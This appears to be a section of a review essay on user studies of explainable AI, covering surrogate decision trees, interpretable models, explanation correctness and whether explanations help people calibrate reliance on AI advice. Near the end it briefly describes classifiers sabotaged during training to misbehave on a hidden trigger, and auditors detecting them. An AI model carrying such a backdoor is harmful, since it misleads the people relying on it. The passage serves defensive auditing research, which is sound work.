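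The correlation between students' trust in the tree and their trust in the AI rose from 0.46 before the training to 0.74 at the end. Linking the two is reasonable if the tree describes the AI well, but the students had no way to check whether it did, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how often each tree agreed with the AI.

The main limitation is that answers were scored against the wine's true region, regardless of what the AI would have said. A student could therefore score well by learning about wine without learning anything about the AI. The experiment shows that a tree helped people do the AI's task, but it cannot show that they understood where the AI goes wrong. An AI with almost no errors would also have given them few mistakes to learn about.

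The researchers could have separated the two with a slightly different test, in which the AI was wrong about 20 of the 60 wines and people were scored on predicting its answers. Someone who knew only the true regions would then get 67 percent, and any higher score would be evidence that the person knew something about the AI's mistakes.

Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, describes an experiment that separated radiologists' understanding of an AI from their medical knowledge. It was part of a research programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The radiologists saw how the AI had judged images for a collapsed lung, and the explanation was similar images from its training data rather than a decision tree. They could predict the AI's judgement better than they could identify the condition, so they had learned something about the AI beyond what they knew of medicine.

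Zhang and colleagues also conclude that people continue to benefit from a tree after they lose access to it. The students' accuracy fell significantly without the tree, though they had still learned something. But they had already sorted 120 wines by then, compared with 60 for the other group before its only test. The dataset contains 130 wines, so at least 50 of the 180 they sorted in total were repeats. Practice could therefore explain part of the lasting benefit.

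### Seeing how a model works and missing its mistakes

The largest experiments on how people use a model they can see are in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In four preregistered experiments, about 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's formula, which in most of the experiments added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The first three experiments also varied whether the model used two features or eight. The researchers chose the models and apartments so that the predictions were the same in nearly every case, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

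In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula with two features were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they did not follow the model's predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box. People with any version of the model estimated prices better than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions.

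Each experiment ended with unusual apartments, including one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so the predicted price was far too high. The table shows whether people who saw the formula corrected such mistakes as well as people who did not.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Correction by people who saw the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
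| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate first | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model after seeing its prediction. If $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $m$ the model's prediction and $u_2$ the final estimate, the weight of advice is

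$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. This weight did not differ significantly between the two-feature formula and the eight-feature black box, so there was no clear sign that people found the simpler, more open model more persuasive.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment supports this, because a message pointing out the odd combination of rooms removed the disadvantage. In the first two experiments, people also guessed the model's prediction just before giving their own price. Those who could see the formula guessed more accurately, so they had an inflated price in mind when they gave their own.

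These were linear models that people saw directly, with no surrogate, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list decision trees among the models still to be tested. A tree might distract people less, since one path contains only a few tests. But if the tree never tests the number of bedrooms, following the path gives the reader no reason to notice that one bedroom and three bathrooms is strange. A surrogate tree might also disagree with the network on exactly these unusual cases.

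In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) used decision trees in the building game Minecraft, where a player and a robot assistant had to build a house together. The assistant chose its actions using small trees, each with two levels and four leaves, and the display could highlight the active path during the game. These trees were the assistant's actual rules, so their fidelity was perfect.

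In a first study, 48 people watched recorded play accompanied by the trees, a short description of what the assistant was doing, or no explanation. The game stopped every two minutes for questions. Explanations did not help people notice what was visibly happening on the screen, but they did help people answer harder questions about how the assistant decides and what it would do next.

A second study measured how well the player and assistant worked together. Explanations helped novices, although the more detailed ones could overload them. Experts did worse with explanations than without. Reading the tree distracted them from the game, and they apparently learned too little from it to compensate. A busy loan officer could face the same trade-off, but an auditor with time to study the tree does not.

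### When an explanation gives partly wrong reasons

A surrogate tree is usually somewhat wrong about the network, and until recently there was no controlled evidence on how much error people can tolerate. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the error directly in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. An added peak or valley in one stretch of each curve alone decided its class. Random peaks and valleys elsewhere looked much like the added one, so people needed the explanation, a coloured highlight, to know which stretch mattered.

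The researchers divided people among four levels of highlight correctness, from a highlight that covered all of the right stretch to one that covered 55 percent of it. People practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for another 20. Guessing would get 50 percent of the predictions right.

| Correctness of the explanation | Correct predictions | People who could state the AI's rule |
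|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The accuracy of people's predictions was clearly lower with an explanation that was 70 percent correct than with a fully correct one, and was almost at the level of guessing. Reducing the explanation's correctness further, to 55 percent, made no meaningful difference. The result for 85 percent was inconclusive, since the data were consistent with both no loss of accuracy and a loss of nearly 15 points.

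The averages don't show how much people differed. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 80 percent of the answers, while many of the others stayed near chance. Of those 23, only 12 could name the pattern the AI used. Nine named something else, such as the trend of the curve, and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned how to use the highlight without learning how the AI decides, and others may have found the rule hard to put into words.

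People's own ratings showed little of this. With fully correct explanations, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI works. When the explanations were 70 percent correct, 40 percent still agreed, although hardly anyone in that group could state the rule.

The percentages do not apply to trees, because correctness here means that the highlight points to the right part of the input, while fidelity measures only how often the tree's answers match the network's. Someone who perfectly reads a tree with 70 percent fidelity will predict the network's answer 70 percent of the time, so understanding cannot fall to chance in the same way. The closest equivalent of a misplaced highlight is a tree that gives the same answers as the network but tests the wrong features, such as rent instead of income.

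Here too, though, an explanation can probably score better without improving the reader's understanding. A bank that raises its tree's fidelity from 93 to 95 percent has improved the tree, but it would have to test its loan officers to find out whether they understand the network any better. Even if the tree matched the network exactly, some of them might still be unable to say what the network relies on.

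### Trust that the network has not earned

More trust is an improvement only if the model deserves it. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment, most law students trusted a model when the rules explaining it left out race and gender, which it used, and listed past jail terms and missed court dates instead. Leaving out race and gender seems to have made the difference, since 70 percent of a second group trusted the model when the rules mentioned none of the four features, but only 10 percent of a third group did when the rules mentioned all four.

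All three sets of rules agreed with the model on between 97 and 99 percent of cases, and the set that persuaded the fewest students to trust the model agreed with it most often. Trust therefore depended on which features the students saw and hardly at all on how well the rules matched the model. In a small follow-up, six other students could explore different explanations of the same model, for example by asking how it treated people of different races, and only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to draw firm conclusions, but letting people question a model seems a promising way to protect them from being misled by a single flattering explanation.

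Honest explanations also vary in their effect on trust. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reviewed 20 papers on explainability, with an average of 285 participants. Explanations increased trust and reliance in several of the papers, particularly for complicated visual tasks, but in others they left trust unchanged, slowed people down or added to their mental effort.

People may also like an explanation they cannot use. *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023) compared tree-based explanations of single predictions with longer explanations of the whole model. On average, people were worse at picking out the relevant features from the longer explanations and rated them as wordier. Many still preferred them without fully understanding them. A bank that chose between two versions of its tree by asking staff which they liked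 better could end up with the one they understood less.

### Decisions made with explanations

DARPA's programme produced the largest collection of user studies on explanations, with about 12,700 participants. Roughly 1,900 were guided by a researcher, and the rest took part on their own, mostly online. According to Turek, who managed the programme, people preferred an AI that explained its decisions to one that did not. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could cancel the benefit. Zhang and colleagues add that many of the tasks were too easy and that the programme emphasised recognising objects in images, so its results provide little evidence about trees.

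Turek also reports that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, but studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly fail to confirm this. If it were generally true, it would be the best argument for giving a loan officer the tree.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice and then saw an AI's suggestion. Among those with no AI experience who read a text explanation, 76.7 percent switched to the AI's answer when they had chosen wrongly and the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, 73.3 percent switched, so the explanations did little to help them tell good suggestions from bad ones.

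*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured people's accuracy in stages. They were right 37.0 percent of the time on their own, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 percent after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose over the stages, although the explanation did not improve their accuracy. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time, so they would have done much better by accepting its answer more often. Judging from the reported statistics, the study had only about 27 participants, enough to detect the large effect of the AI's answer but not a small effect of the explanation.

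Explanations can also raise accuracy without improving anybody's judgement. Take a task with two possible answers and an AI that is right in a share $a$ of cases. If an explanation makes people follow right advice more often by $\Delta_r$ and wrong advice more often by $\Delta_w$, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = a\,\Delta_r - (1-a)\,\Delta_w$$

If an AI is right 75 percent of the time, and an explanation makes people follow its advice 4 percentage points more often whether the advice is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by 2 points. They gain 3 points from following more right advice and lose 1 from following more wrong advice. A sentence telling them to trust the AI could have the same effect, so a test of understanding should report how often people follow the advice separately for right and wrong advice.

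*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts reliance as appropriate when people accept right advice or override wrong advice. Adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when its advice was broken down by type of input. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that was not significant. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people distinguish right advice from wrong.

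Explanations written by language models had a similar effect in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). People who saw only the AI's predictions followed the right ones more often than the wrong ones. Adding explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and average accuracy did not improve. The paper also cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, in which people often decided no better with explanations based on features or rules, the type a surrogate tree provides, than with the AI's prediction alone.

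Some results are better. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*, when people without medical training had an explanation, their majority answer matched the experts' answer more often. Such a gain could come from better judgement or from being more willing to follow an AI that is usually right.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured understanding of the model more directly, by showing people new cases without the model's prediction or an explanation. It compared no explanation with three kinds: the importance of each feature, a single changed value that would alter the outcome, and a range of such values. Only the ranges significantly improved both understanding of the model and the trust people demonstrated.

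This is encouraging for trees, because their tests already divide values into ranges. The loan tree shows a refused applicant with a clean history that any income of 30,000 or more would be enough, not just 31,000. If the tree is a surrogate, someone still has to check that the change would also alter the network's decision. *LIMEtree* (2020), which builds a surrogate tree around a single case, does this by sending what-if questions to the black box when the tree's answer might be wrong.

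### Looking for faults before anyone relies on the network

Most of these experiments put people under pressure to decide one case after another. A developer or auditor can instead read a tree to predict where the network will fail, then test those cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this with their own model. They saw from its formula that it overvalued extra bathrooms, and designed the three-bathroom apartment to exploit that. Seeing the same formula had kept participants from noticing the model's mistake.

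DARPA's programme includes a comparable case. Someone can sabotage an image classifier during training so that it gives a wrong answer whenever a picture contains a hidden trigger, such as a small patch of colour. Turek reports that a person using an explanation tool to find and test possible triggers identified sabotaged classifiers better than the automated systems of 2020 did alone.

Neither example involves a surrogate tree. To test whether a tree helps auditors find faults, researchers could build networks with known faults, such as a loan network that penalises applicants over 60. Every auditor would have access to the network, but only half would also get a tree. The researchers would count the real faults each group finds and the false ones it reports. False reports matter because an auditor who trusts the tree may report a fault that the network does not have.
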